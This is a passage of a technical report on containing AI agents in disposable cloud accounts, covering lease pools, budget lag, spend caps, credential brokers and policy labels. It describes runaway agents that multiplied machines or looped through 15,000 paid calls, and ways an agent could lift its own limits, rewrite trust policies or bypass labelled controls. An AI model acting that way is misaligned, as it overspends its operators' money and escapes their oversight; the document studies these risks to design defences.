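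A better arrangement would give each agent its own identity in the directory and record a named person as its owner. The lease request has fields for comments and tags, which could hold the owner's name and the task number. When a manager assigns a lease to another user, Innovation Sandbox requires the manager to tick a box accepting the terms of service on that user's behalf, so the process already includes a responsible person.

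#### Who requests and extends it

Only managers and administrators can request a lease for someone else. Managers can also approve requests, unfreeze accounts, extend leases and increase budgets. Giving the manager role to the program that coordinates the agents, or to an agent, would grant all of these powers. An agent with that role could remove the limits on its own lease.

One solution is to put a small program between the agents and the leasing software. The program holds the manager role, and agents can ask it only for a lease from a fixed template. AWS allows templates that are visible to managers but not to users, which would suit this. The program should be ordinary code with no language model, and it should run in an account that the agents can't reach. It could also end a lease as soon as the task is finished rather than at expiry.

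A person should decide whether to extend a lease. An agent stuck in a loop will give a plausible reason for needing more time, and so will one that is nearly finished, but someone who knows the task can usually tell them apart by looking at the agent's work so far. If nobody is available to decide, the lease should expire. This will sometimes waste useful work, so the agent has to save its work as it goes.

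#### Saving unfinished work

Nobody can reactivate a terminated lease. NDX advises its users to export their code, save their templates and commit anything valuable to a Git repository (a store of files and their past versions) before the session ends. Innovation Sandbox can send a warning a set number of hours before the lease ends, and AWS gives five hours as an example.

Both measures need changes to work for an agent. Innovation Sandbox sends its warnings by email, so the coordinating program has to pass them on to the agent. On a six-hour lease, a warning with five hours left would arrive only one hour after the start. An account can also reach its budget long before it expires, so the time warning may never come. The agent should therefore save its work to a repository outside the account after every significant step, even if it hasn't received a warning.

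An agent that builds only from saved templates could continue its work in a new account after losing the old one. Britain's Ministry of Justice wipes its development accounts with AWS Nuke every Sunday, and teams can have their resources rebuilt automatically from their Terraform templates, according to *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis*. Templates don't restore data, though. Terraform could have rebuilt DataTalks.Club's deleted database server but not its contents, so an agent also needs to copy any important data out of the account.

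An administrator can also save the whole account by ejecting it from the pool. AWS presents this as a route from prototype to production, but its *Sandbox OU* guidance says customers shouldn't promote sandbox accounts to production. The guidance is the better advice for agents, because after an agent has spent hours in an account with broad permissions, no one may know everything it has created there. It would be safer to review the agent's templates and build from them in a clean account, keeping the ejected one only long enough to copy out what the templates don't cover.

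### A reused account or a new one

A customer could avoid wiping accounts by opening a new one for each task and closing it afterward. A new account contains nothing from an earlier holder, and no forgotten policy elsewhere refers to it. Its bill covers only that task.

AWS describes an AI hackathon at a large European telecommunications company, for which the team created 246 accounts in under four hours, or about one a minute. They used Control Tower, AWS's service for setting up accounts to a standard pattern, and doubled the speed by running several batches at once. Each account needed its own email address, so the team prepared files with the names and addresses in advance. Innovation Sandbox then took over the new accounts and leased them to participants. It removed participants' access after 14 days and deleted their resources after 21. The organizers moved promising projects to permanent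 accounts.

At that speed, a company could easily open 200 accounts a day for its agents, but closing them is harder. Under AWS's rules as of 2025, a large organization could close only 10% of its member accounts in any 30 days, and AWS kept each closed account for 90 days before deleting it permanently. An organization with 5,000 accounts could close 500 in 30 days. If it ran 200 tasks a day and closed an account after each one, it would reach that limit in two and a half days. Because organizations also have a maximum size, AWS advises customers who need more than several thousand sandbox accounts to recycle them or set up additional organizations.

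Google Cloud projects are easier to treat as disposable because they don't need their own email addresses. In 2025, Google Cloud kept a deleted project recoverable for 30 days before removing it. Azure stopped billing a canceled subscription immediately but could keep its data for up to 90 days. All three providers change these limits and raise some of them for individual customers, so a company planning to open thousands of accounts should check which limits apply to it.

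For frequent, short tasks on AWS, a reused pool is the only practical choice of the two. A new account makes more sense for an occasional task that needs an unusually clean start, such as testing untrusted software. A customer can also reuse accounts for most tasks and retire any account whose wipe failed or whose last agent behaved strangely. The limit on account closures is high enough to allow this.

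### How many accounts a pool needs

The average number of accounts in use follows from a simple formula, an example of what queueing theorists call Little's law:

accounts in use = leases per hour × (lease hours + wipe hours)

Suppose agents carry out 200 tasks a day, each with a six-hour lease and a one-hour wipe. That is 8.33 leases an hour, and each occupies an account for seven hours, so about 58 accounts are in use on average. Of these, 50 are on lease and 8 are being wiped. With the default limit of three leases per user, the 50 leases would need at least 17 identities.

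A pool of exactly 58 accounts would run out about half the time. If tasks start at random times, independently of each other, the number of accounts in use has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or about 7.6. A pool of 77 would then be enough about 99% of the time. But tasks often don't start independently, because people start them during working hours or a coordinating program starts many at once.

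The formula also shows which changes matter most:

| Situation, with 200 tasks a day | Leases per hour × hours occupied | Accounts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour leases, one-hour wipe | 8.33 × 7 | 58 |
| The same, but all tasks start within eight hours | 25 × 7 | 175 at the peak |
| The wipe takes its maximum of 12 hours | 8.33 × 18 | 150 |
| Each lease ends after 20 minutes | 8.33 × 1.33 | 11 |
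| Accounts rest for 72 hours after the wipe | 8.33 × 79 | 658 |
| Accounts rest for 91 days after the wipe | 8.33 × 2,191 | 18,258 |

Ending leases promptly saves the most. With 20-minute leases, an account spends three times as long being wiped as it does in use, so speeding up the wipe would save more than shortening the tasks further. Leases this short are possible only if the program that holds the manager role ends each one as soon as the agent finishes, because Innovation Sandbox checks for expired leases only on a schedule.

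The last two rows come from the British deployment. One holder's charges can keep arriving after the account passes to the next, so CDDO keeps each account out of use for a period after wiping it. CDDO's *NDX:Try AWS Architecture Documentation* (2026) gave this wait as 72 hours in February 2026, when the pool had nine accounts. By March, according to CDDO's *Billing Separator* (2026), the wait had grown to 91 days, about three monthly billing periods. CDDO says the wait also allows time for quotas to recover after the previous holder has used them up.

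The longer rest requires many more accounts. In February, with 24-hour leases and a one-hour wipe, nine accounts could have supported about 2.2 leases a day. By March the pool had up to 110 accounts, but once each had finished its first lease, they could support only about 1.2 a day. CDDO calls the 91-day rest a temporary workaround and lets administrators exempt individual accounts. At 200 tasks a day, the same rule would require over 18,000 accounts, far more than the several thousand at which AWS suggests recycling accounts. A company with many agents would need another way to separate one task's charges from the next.

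Quarantine also reduces the pool. If 2% of wipes fail and the pool handles 200 tasks a day, four accounts enter quarantine daily. If an administrator takes two days to fix each one, about eight accounts are out of use at any time. If nobody fixes them, a pool of 77 loses all its accounts in less than three weeks. CDDO has an alarm for when fewer than 10 accounts are available, and others for accounts that get stuck for about an hour while entering or leaving the pool. Administrators can't rely entirely on the Innovation Sandbox screen, because it shows accounts in their 91-day rest as available.

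When the pool runs out, the simplest response is to make tasks wait. CDDO's approval program queues requests and checks for a free account every 30 minutes. That wait is tolerable for a council employee but long for a 20-minute task, so a system for agents should check more often or start the next task as soon as a wipe finishes. AWS instead limits demand for the free sandboxes it offers to people taking its workshops. These sandboxes last eight hours and are ready within 15 minutes, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Free Sandbox Environments for Workshops* (2026). *AWS Builder Centre expands with free sandbox workshops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that each person can use one at a time and request one a week. A company could set a similar limit for each agent's owner, so that one person's runaway team of agents can't take every account in the pool.

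## Budgets: how overspending is detected and stopped

An agent's spending continues for a time after it exceeds the cloud account's budget. The provider can take a day to calculate what the agent has spent, and a program then has to detect the overspending and respond. The agent's machines keep running in the meantime, so the cost of this delay depends mostly on how fast the agent can spend.

### From usage to action

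Suppose an agent starts a machine in an AWS account with a $100 budget. Several things have to happen before the budget has any effect:

1. The machine runs, and the service that provides it records the usage as a quantity, such as hours or gigabytes.
2. The billing system turns the quantity into a cost. In *AWS*, an online thread started by nprateem, a commenter who once fixed a pricing error at AWS explains that the services report quantities without prices. The billing system then matches each record to a "pricing plan," which gives the unit and the price per unit.
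3. The cost appears in the billing data, up to 24 hours after the usage.
4. A program compares the total with the budget. AWS Budgets, the provider's own tool, does this up to three times a day, according to AWS. Innovation Sandbox does it once an hour.
5. If the total is too high, the program sends an email, blocks new machines, freezes the account or wipes it.
6. Whatever the action leaves in place continues to cost money.

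Frequent checks don't help much when the data is late. AWS promises only that Cost Explorer refreshes its cost data at least once every 24 hours, so a program that checks every hour may compare the same figure with the budget 24 times.

The action can also be slow to take effect. AWS has published a "circuit breaker" that removes users' access to a sandbox account when it goes over budget, but anyone already signed in keeps their access until their session expires, which by default can take an hour.

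### How far spending can overshoot

The steps above give a simple formula:

final spend ≈ budget + burn rate × (billing lag + check interval + time to act) + continuing charges

The burn rate is the money spent per hour. The billing lag is the time between using a resource and its cost appearing in the data. Continuing charges are what the account still costs after the action. The formula gives the worst-case overshoot when it uses the longest lag and the longest wait for a check. An agent that crosses its budget just before a refresh will overshoot by less.

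The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about a day, or about $272 an hour. At that rate it would have crossed a $100 budget in about 22 minutes. With a 24-hour lag, hourly checks and an instant shutdown, the spending would in the worst case have stopped 25 hours later, at about $6,900. The operator noticed the charge on their card sooner than that, after about a day.

If the agent could spend only $1 an hour, it would take 100 hours to reach the same budget. The same 25-hour delay would add $25, for a total of $125.

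The DN42 figure is based on a constant burn rate, but the agent kept adding copies of its machines, so it was probably spending faster at the end of the day than at the start. If the burn rate had risen steadily from zero, the agent would have taken about three hours to spend $100, and the bill would have reached about $8,900 by the time the budget stopped it. An average rate therefore understates how far an agent that keeps adding machines will overshoot its budget.

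Criminals who take over a company's access to language models can spend even faster. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a warning from Google's security teams about such takeovers. In some cases, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day.

| Case | Burn rate per hour | Time to spend $100 | Spent in 5 minutes | Spent in 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
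| An agent with a low limit | $1 | 100 hours | $0.08 | $25 |
| One copy of the five DN42 machines | $10.80 | 9 hours | $0.90 | $270 |
| The DN42 agent, on average | $272 | 22 minutes | $23 | $6,800 |
| The agency whose keys attackers used for AI models | $583 | 10 minutes | $49 | $14,600 |
| A company losing $100,000 a day | $4,167 | 86 seconds | $347 | $104,000 |

Setting a lower budget barely changes the result for a fast spender. With a budget of zero, the DN42 agent would still have cost about $6,800. It is more useful to turn the formula around and ask what burn rate the customer can afford:

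highest safe burn rate = acceptable overshoot ÷ total delay

With a 25-hour delay, a customer who can accept an overshoot of $100 has to keep the agent's spending below $4 an hour. One of the DN42 machines, at about $2.15 an hour, would fit under that limit, but two would not.

### Why an end date isn't enough

The leasing software can enforce an expiry time with only a clock and no billing data, so during its lease an agent can spend at most the burn rate multiplied by the lease's length.

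| Lease | At $272 an hour | At $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $6,528 | $24 |
| 6 hours | $1,632 | $6 |
| 20 minutes | $91 | $0.33 |

The lease limits how long the agent can use the account, but not how fast it can spend. With a 24-hour lease, the DN42 agent could still have run up almost exactly the same bill. For a 20-minute task, though, expiry gives useful protection even at that rate of spending.

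Ending the lease also has to remove the machines. The expiry of the DN42 agent's key would have stopped new requests, but the machines the agent had already started would have kept running. A wipe removes them, but can take up to 12 hours.

On a short lease, the expiry time rather than the budget may be what limits spending. The British government's NDX:Try offers 24 hours and $50. Some of the first day's costs may not appear until the lease is over, when the budget can no longer stop them. To be sure of staying within $50, the holder has to spend less than about $2.08 an hour. The problem is worse for an agent with a 20-minute task, because all its costs may appear after it has finished.

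A customer can limit how fast an agent spends money by setting a low quota on the number of processors the account can run and using an SCP to forbid large machines. The machines that the DN42 agent chose cost about 4.5 cents per processor per hour, so a quota of 20 processors would limit spending on similar machines to about $0.90 an hour. AWS sets these quotas separately for each region and for several families of machine, so the SCP also has to block the regions and families that the agent doesn't need. AI models, load balancers and network traffic need separate limits.

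Some purchases are charged all at once, so they have no burn rate. For example, a program can pay AWS in advance for one or three years of computing capacity with a single request. Neither a short lease nor a quota on running machines would limit the loss, so an agent's account should have an SCP that blocks these purchases.

### What the providers' controls stop

#### AWS

An ordinary AWS budget only sends alerts, but a customer can attach an action to it. The action can apply an SCP or another restrictive policy, or stop particular virtual machines and databases. The customer chooses whether it runs automatically or waits for approval. Waiting for approval adds the approver's response time to the delay, and each additional hour costs $272 at the DN42 rate.

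A policy that forbids new machines doesn't turn off the ones already running. Stopping them lowers the bill, though AWS still charges for their disks. If the agent has set up an Auto Scaling group, however, AWS may treat a stopped machine as broken and start a replacement. The policy might not prevent this, because the group starts machines through a service-linked role, which SCPs don't restrict. A dependable shutdown has to set the size of every such group to zero first.

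In the circuit breaker that AWS published, a budget alert triggers a Lambda function that removes users' assignments in IAM Identity Center or replaces them with read-only access. Machines continue to run. An agent that doesn't get its credentials through Identity Center also keeps its access, so this design would need changes before it could control agents.

The function also has to run in the management account, because AWS doesn't let a delegated account create budget alerts for other accounts. AWS accepts this as a trade-off and gives the function only the permissions it needs. This is one more reason for a company to keep its agents out of the management account.

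AWS can also trigger alerts based on forecast rather than actual spending. A forecast can warn about a slow rise before it reaches the budget, but AWS says forecasts cause more false alarms, especially early in a billing period. Forecasts suit agents' accounts poorly because a new account has almost no spending history, and a reused one has the previous holder's. They also rely on the same late data, so they can't warn about a burst of spending that began an hour ago.

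The monthly spend limit on AWS's new projects is closer to a hard limit, but it isn't yet open to all customers.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud introduced spend caps as a public preview on July 28, 2026. They act faster than AWS's budget actions because Google estimates the cost from usage and list prices instead of waiting for the final cost data. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) states that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. At the DN42 rate, a five-minute delay would cost $23.

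However, each cap covers only one service in one project for one calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The first two provide AI models, and the last two run customers' code without requiring them to manage a machine. Virtual machines aren't on the list, so a cap would not have stopped an agent that behaved like DN42's.

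When a cap triggers, Google blocks new use of that service in that project. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them. Google doesn't delete anything, and it keeps charging for storage and other resources that exist even when no one is using them.

Some of the rules matter more for agents than for people:

- The cap ends automatically on the first day of the next month. If an agent stuck in a loop hits its cap on October 31 and nobody fixes it, it can start spending again on November 1.
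- Once someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.
- Anyone with the right permission on the project can lift the cap. An agent's role should leave that permission out.
- A project that changes hands in the middle of a month keeps its running total. The second holder may find that the first has used up most of the cap.
- The estimate ignores discounts. A customer who pays 20% below list price would hit a $100 cap after spending about $80.

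These caps are a strong reason to give each agent its own project. In a shared project, an agent stuck in a loop could use up the Gemini cap and cut off every other program in the project that uses Gemini. With separate projects, only the agent that overspent stops.

Google's older method can stop everything in a project, including virtual machines. A budget sends a message to a small program, which disconnects the project from its billing account. This stops even free services, according to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, and Google has warned that some resources may not recover. The budget message comes late, so Google doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within the budget.

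Two details in Google's example code could cause problems for a customer who copies it. The Python version starts in simulation mode, where it writes "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" in the log but leaves billing on until someone changes a setting. The setup script also puts the program in the project it is meant to shut down and makes the program's identity an administrator of the whole billing account. An agent with broad permissions in that project could change the program, or use its identity to interfere with billing for other projects. The program belongs in a separate project that the agent can't access.

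#### Azure

Azure has a true spending limit, but only on subscriptions that come with credit, such as free trials and the subscriptions that give Visual Studio subscribers monthly credit. As of 2025, the limit equaled the credit, and customers could remove it but not change the amount. When the credit ran out, Azure shut down the virtual machines and left stored data readable. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions and those under an enterprise agreement had no such limit.

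A company that runs agents on ordinary subscriptions therefore has to use Azure's budgets, which can send alerts or start a program the customer has written. Microsoft said in 2025 that costs usually appeared within 8 to 24 hours and that it checked budgets once a day. In the worst case, the delay would be about 48 hours, and spending at the DN42 rate would reach about $13,000 in that time.

#### Stripe Projects

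Stripe, the payments company, limits how much an agent can pay instead of what it can use. Stripe Projects lets an agent sign up for and buy other companies' services. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that agents could use Stripe Projects to open a Cloudflare account, buy a web domain and put an application online. The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to add a payment method, but the agent can do the rest.

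Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare and sends a payment token, so Cloudflare can bill the user without the agent seeing a card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that users can now set a different cap for each provider and see all the spending in one place.

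The default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, and Stripe Projects has 49 providers. An agent that used every one could spend $4,900 a month without exceeding a limit. A user who wants to spend $100 a month in total has to set lower caps or monitor total spending.

The limit works best for purchases with a fixed price, such as domains, because the charge and the purchase happen together. For services that bill by usage, Cloudflare's announcement doesn't explain whether the service stops at $100 or keeps running and leaves the user with a debt. Stripe Projects also doesn't always create a separate account. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the agent asks for access to that account and whatever is already in it.

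#### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it covers | Delay | What it stops or destroys | What can keep costing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget action that applies an SCP | Whole accounts | Up to a day for data, plus up to 8 hours or so between checks | New use of the services that the SCP denies | Everything already running |
| AWS budget action that stops machines | Chosen virtual machines and databases | The same | The chosen machines | Disks, other services, automatic replacements |
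| Innovation Sandbox's maximum budget | One leased account | Up to a day, plus an hour | Deletes everything it can | Anything the wipe misses |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One of four services in one project | Minutes for AI services | New use of that service | Requests in progress, storage, all other services |
| Disabling billing in Google Cloud | One project | Often a day, sometimes longer | Every service, possibly with loss of data | Usage that hasn't yet reached the bill |
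| Azure's spending limit | Subscriptions with credit | Depends on when usage reaches the bill | The subscription's services | Purchases that the credit doesn't cover |
| Stripe Projects | Payments to one provider | None for fixed-price purchases | Further payments that month | Possibly services billed by usage |

None of these controls would have stopped an agent's virtual machines within minutes on an ordinary company account. To stop them that quickly, the customer has to monitor something other than costs.

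### Watching requests instead of costs

CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, shows a request to create a machine (RunInstances) within minutes, long before AWS works out what the machine costs. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts on three calls before giving an agent any credentials: RunInstances, CreateStack (which builds a set of resources from a template) and InvokeModel (which uses an AI model).

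Such an alert would have reached the DN42 operator much earlier. The first copy of the five machines would have cost only about $1.80 in its first ten minutes. The second copy would have triggered another alert, and by the third it would have been obvious that something was wrong.

The alert should also start a program, because an email sent in the middle of the night may not be read in time to stop the spending. The log entry gives the type and number of new machines. The program can look up their prices and add those of the machines already running to get the account's burn rate. If that exceeds a set limit, the program can freeze the account and stop the machines. This takes more work than an alert on every new machine, but it won't interrupt an agent that has a good reason to start ten small machines.

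The method misses costs that don't begin with a logged request. Network traffic, for example, can be expensive even when nobody creates anything new. By default, CloudTrail doesn't record each run of a Lambda function or each file a program reads, so an agent that creates one cheap function and runs it ten million times would leave only one creation event in the log. Customers can pay to log individual runs, or limit how many copies of a function can run at once.

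Providers also offer tools that look for unusual costs. Google's early anomaly alerts compare a project's daily AI costs with its past pattern and list the three items that contribute most to an increase. This works for an agent with a long-lived project, but a project opened for a single task has no past pattern. In June 2026, AWS (2026) added an AI tool that traces an unusual cost to particular API calls and the identities that made them. It can save hours of searching, but only after AWS has detected the cost.

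### Spending $50,000 in under an hour

Some agents spend so fast that even a short delay is expensive. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security-consulting business Mandiant, describes a runaway agent that ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and it also supplied the headline for Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

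A global financial-services company assigned an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record, making more paid calls with each attempt. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

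That is about $3.33 a call and at least $833 a minute. At that rate, the agent would have spent a $100 budget in about seven seconds. A control that relied on day-old billing data could not have stopped the agent, because the episode ended before the first charges had to appear.

Google's spend caps might have worked better if the agent was calling one of the four services they cover, but Churchill doesn't name the API. A cap that triggered after five minutes would have saved a lot of money, but the agent would still have spent about $4,200, or 42 times the budget.

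Churchill argues that the limit has to sit in front of each paid call. One way to build this is to send every call through a small program that keeps a running total:

1. The agent asks the program to make a call.
2. The program works out the most the call could cost. For a language model, this comes from the length of the input and the maximum length of the answer.
3. It adds that amount to the total. If the new total would exceed the budget, it refuses the call and alerts a person.
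4. Otherwise it makes the call, then replaces the estimate with the real cost.

At $3.33 a call, a $100 budget would have stopped the agent after 30 calls. A limit on the number of calls would also have worked. Churchill imagines the agent stopping at call 200, by which point it would have spent about $670.

The same approach can cover machines if the account has an expiry time. A machine at $2.15 an hour could cost about $52 in an account with 24 hours left. With a $100 budget, the program would allow one such machine and refuse the second. Before making each request, the program has to check the budget and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise, two agents sharing a budget could both spend the last $50.

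This gives a much firmer limit than a billing alert, but somebody has to build the program and keep its prices up to date. It also works only if the agent can't bypass the program, for example by making calls with its own key. The approach is easiest for language models, where nearly all the cost comes from one kind of call, and hardest for an agent that can use any of a cloud provider's hundreds of services.

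A spending limit wouldn't have fully protected the company's transactions, since the agent could have damaged the records in its first few attempts. Churchill's other recommendations address that problem by having the agent stop and ask for help when its tool fails, and by allowing it only to propose corrections. *Token Budgets* catalogs 63 overruns, which shows that failure to stop is common enough for a company to plan for it.

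### When the billing data is wrong

Automatic shutdowns can stop an account that hasn't overspent, because the billing data can be badly wrong. In July 2026, an AWS billing bug began showing customers enormous estimated charges. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (2026) describes one user who had paid $0.19 the month before and saw an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. Others saw estimates of up to $2.5 trillion.

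The wrong figures first appeared at 7:38 p.m. Pacific time on July 16, according to AWS's statement in The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026). AWS's alarms detected the anomaly eight minutes later but didn't stop the calculation or alert any engineers. Customer complaints alerted them more than four hours later. AWS traced the error to a configuration change that had broken its unit conversions. The commenter in nprateem's thread gives the example of a system charging 5 cents per byte instead of 5 cents per gigabyte, which multiplies the price by a billion.

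AWS confirmed that the error set off false budget and anomaly alerts. It didn't say whether any automatic actions had run, and no published report of one is known. Some could well have run, because budget actions use the same figures as the alerts, and an action set to the same threshold should have run too. tbreak raises the same possibility but treats it as theoretical. At least one user, posting on Reddit, reported having "panicked and destroyed everything on this account."

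The false figures lasted for more than 34 hours, and AWS paused updates while it fixed them. During that time, a budget couldn't have detected real overspending either. An agent that began spending at the DN42 rate when the error started could have run up over $9,000 before the data was corrected. A second cost tool wouldn't necessarily have helped. Cloudability's *AWS* (2026), a status notice from a company that analyzes cloud costs, shows that the company's data came from AWS and would need another 24 hours to recover.

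The error shows why it matters whether a budget freezes an account or wipes it. Suppose a company has 50 agents working in leased accounts when every account appears to have spent a billion dollars. If the software wipes the accounts, the company loses all the work that the agents haven't saved elsewhere. If it freezes them, the agents lose some time and their machines keep running up charges. At $1 an hour per account, a 34-hour freeze would cost $1,700, and the agents could then resume their work.

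In Innovation Sandbox, setting a freeze threshold below the maximum budget doesn't always prevent a wipe. If a manager sets the freeze at $40 and the maximum budget at $50, a false figure of a billion dollars exceeds both at once, and exceeding the maximum budget leads to a wipe. AWS lets the manager avoid this by setting a freeze threshold and a maximum duration but no maximum budget. If the overspending were real, however, the machines would keep running until the lease expired, unless the freeze also triggered a program to stop them.

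For most agents, the best automatic response to a budget alert is to freeze the account and stop its machines, but delete nothing until later. Stopping a machine erases its memory but keeps its disk, and a 100-gigabyte disk costs only about $8 a month. Deleting the disk immediately would save very little compared with the value of the data that could be lost.

Limiting the burn rate also helps expose false data. If an account can spend at most $1 an hour and its lease began five hours ago, it can't have spent more than about $5. The software can treat any much larger figure as an error and call a person instead of acting. This would catch even the errors that worried The Stack most, in which a customer's estimate rose sharply but stayed believable. Without a known maximum rate, the software couldn't tell a false $900 bill from a real one.

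## Credentials: how an agent gets in, and what multiplies with the accounts

The DN42 agent held an AWS key that had about a week left, and it spent the money in a day. An agent in a leased account needs credentials that expire when the lease ends, and it shouldn't be able to renew them itself. A broker can handle this. It is a small program outside the agent's control that has permission to access the account and gives the agent temporary credentials.

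Developers often give the agent their own credentials, which is simpler. According to a post on AWS's security blog, these usually carry broad permissions that were reasonable only because a person decided when to use them. They also undo the separation between accounts. If a developer's laptop holds a sign-in for production, an agent running there may be able to use it, even if the agent has its own sandbox account.

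### From a lease to a temporary key

On AWS, a broker could work like this:

1. The agent asks for access and gives its task number. The broker looks up the lease and checks that it is active and belongs to this agent.
2. The broker calls AssumeRole, the AWS request for taking on a role. The role in the leased account has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. Here the list contains only the broker.
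3. In the same request, the broker sets how long the session lasts and can narrow its permissions. It can also put the task number in the session's name, which then appears in AWS's logs.
4. AWS returns a key ID, a secret key and a session token. The broker passes them to the agent, which signs its requests with them.
5. When the credentials expire, the agent has to ask again, and the broker repeats the first check.

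According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour. The maximum falls to one hour if the caller is already using a role, as a broker running on AWS normally would be. An agent with a six-hour lease would therefore need at least six sets of credentials.

Because of the 15-minute minimum, AWS can't issue a session that ends on time when a lease has only ten minutes left, so the broker has to refuse. The broker can avoid this by shortening the session before it. With 70 minutes left, for example, it should issue a session of 55 minutes instead of 60, which leaves 15 minutes for one more.

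Innovation Sandbox gives its users access through a staff sign-in service, so a broker for agents would have to be added. But its cleaning program already enters accounts much as a broker would. According to CDDO's notes, the program takes on an intermediate role in the central account and then a cleanup role in the sandbox account.

Anyone who takes over the broker can enter every leased account, so the broker belongs in an account that no agent can reach. Its only important permission should be to assume one named role in each sandbox account. A service control policy (SCP) should stop agents from editing that role, because an agent with administrator rights in its account could otherwise add someone else to the role's trust policy.

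Some designs never give the agent a working key. zabuqasem, in *AWS Security Digest #260*, summarizes one in which the agent signs its requests with stand-in keys, and a proxy checks each request and signs it again with the real credentials. Stolen stand-in keys are useless to anyone who can't reach the proxy, and the operator can cut the agent off there at once. But the agent stops working if the proxy fails, because every request has to pass through it. In comments to the American standards agency NIST, the company Project Navi proposes a similar separation, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged "runner" in separate containers.

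Short-lived credentials are probably enough for most sandbox accounts. They also work with ready-made coding assistants, which can get their AWS credentials through a local helper program that calls the broker.

### Narrowing a session and capping what it creates

A session policy is a set of permissions that the broker attaches when it takes on the role. The session can do only what both the role and the session policy allow. If a role can change anything in the account but the task is to write a cost report, the broker can attach AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy so that the agent can look but not change anything. The next task can use the same role with a different session policy, so the operator doesn't have to create a new role for each kind of task.

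A session policy that the broker writes for a single request can't exceed 2,048 characters, which is enough to name a few buckets but not to describe everything a complicated deployment needs. The broker can also attach up to ten policies already stored in the account.

A session policy limits an agent's session but not the identities that the session creates. Suppose the policy lets the agent create roles and Lambda functions but not start machines. The agent could still create a role that can start machines and attach it to a function that starts them.

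A permissions boundary closes this gap because it stays attached to a role after the session ends. The operator lets the agent create roles only if each one has the boundary attached, and doesn't let the agent change or remove the boundary. The boundary then caps whatever permissions the agent gives a new role.

Leaving aside access that a resource's own policy grants, the limits combine as an overlap:

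what a session may do = role's permissions ∩ session policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ SCPs

| Limit | Who sets it | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session policy | The broker | One session | Until the credentials expire |
| Permissions boundary | The security team | Each role or user it is attached to | Until someone removes it |
| SCP | The organization's administrators | Nearly every identity in the account | Until someone detaches it or moves the account |

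A team that can manage only one of these should start with the SCP, since it covers roles that nobody thought to restrict. Session policies are the easiest to skip in an empty sandbox account, where broad permissions do little harm, but they become more useful once the account holds something worth protecting.

### Starting without a stored key

The broker has to identify the agent making each request and prove its own identity to AWS. If either step relies on a permanent key, the operator still has to protect that key.

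Federated workload identity removes that first key. The platform running a program gives it a short-lived signed token identifying it. The program presents the token to AWS, which checks the signature against an identity provider that the account's administrator has approved. If the trust policy accepts the program, AWS returns temporary credentials. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* lists this as a standard method, called AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity. A broker running outside AWS can use it to get AWS credentials, and agents can prove their identity to the broker with the same kind of token.

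NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends building on existing standards, including SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities, and OAuth 2.0, which lets one party delegate limited access to another. It argues that short-lived agents should have equally short-lived credentials, and that each agent needs its own identity, tied to whoever operates it.

The trust policy still has to name the exact project or workload. If it accepts any program the provider authenticates, and the provider is a public code-hosting service, a stranger's program might qualify.

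### How AWS marks an agent's calls

When an agent uses a person's role, AWS normally can't tell which of them sent a request. AWS has partly solved this with a managed server that gives agents access to its services. The server became generally available on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026). It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, and can call more than 15,000 AWS API operations with the user's existing credentials.

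Every request that passes through the server gets two labels. One, aws:ViaAWSMCPService, is set to "true," and the other identifies the server. Policies can use these labels, for example to block file deletion when the first label is true. A developer can then still delete a file directly, but an agent using the same role through the server can't. AWS adds the labels, so the agent can't forge or remove them.

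Companies that run their own MCP servers don't get these labels. Their servers can attach a tag such as "AccessType: AI" when they take on a role, and policies can check for the tag instead. This works only if nobody has tampered with the server's code.

The labels have a large gap, which AWS acknowledges. Most coding agents can also run commands on the computer where they work. If an agent runs the AWS command for deleting a file, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no label. The rule against deletion doesn't apply, because AWS can't distinguish the request from one the developer sent.

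AWS recommends limiting the role itself and, where possible, removing the agent's general command tool. Removing it suits an agent that only answers questions about cloud costs, but a coding agent can do little without one. If only agents use the role, the operator can reverse the rule and allow actions only when the label is present. AWS would then refuse a direct command because no permission would match it.

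The labels matter less in a dedicated account. If only agents can take on a role, every request from that role comes from an agent or something an agent started, whichever route the request took.

Two details could catch out an operator who adopts the managed server:

- AWS records calls made through it as "data events," which a customer has to switch on in the CloudTrail log. An operator who relies on an alert for new machines should test that it still fires when the request comes through the server.
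- Older policies that blocked the server by denying actions such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp no longer have any effect, according to AWS's troubleshooting notes. The operator has to rewrite them using the new labels, or agents may regain access that someone had deliberately blocked.

### The $14,000 key

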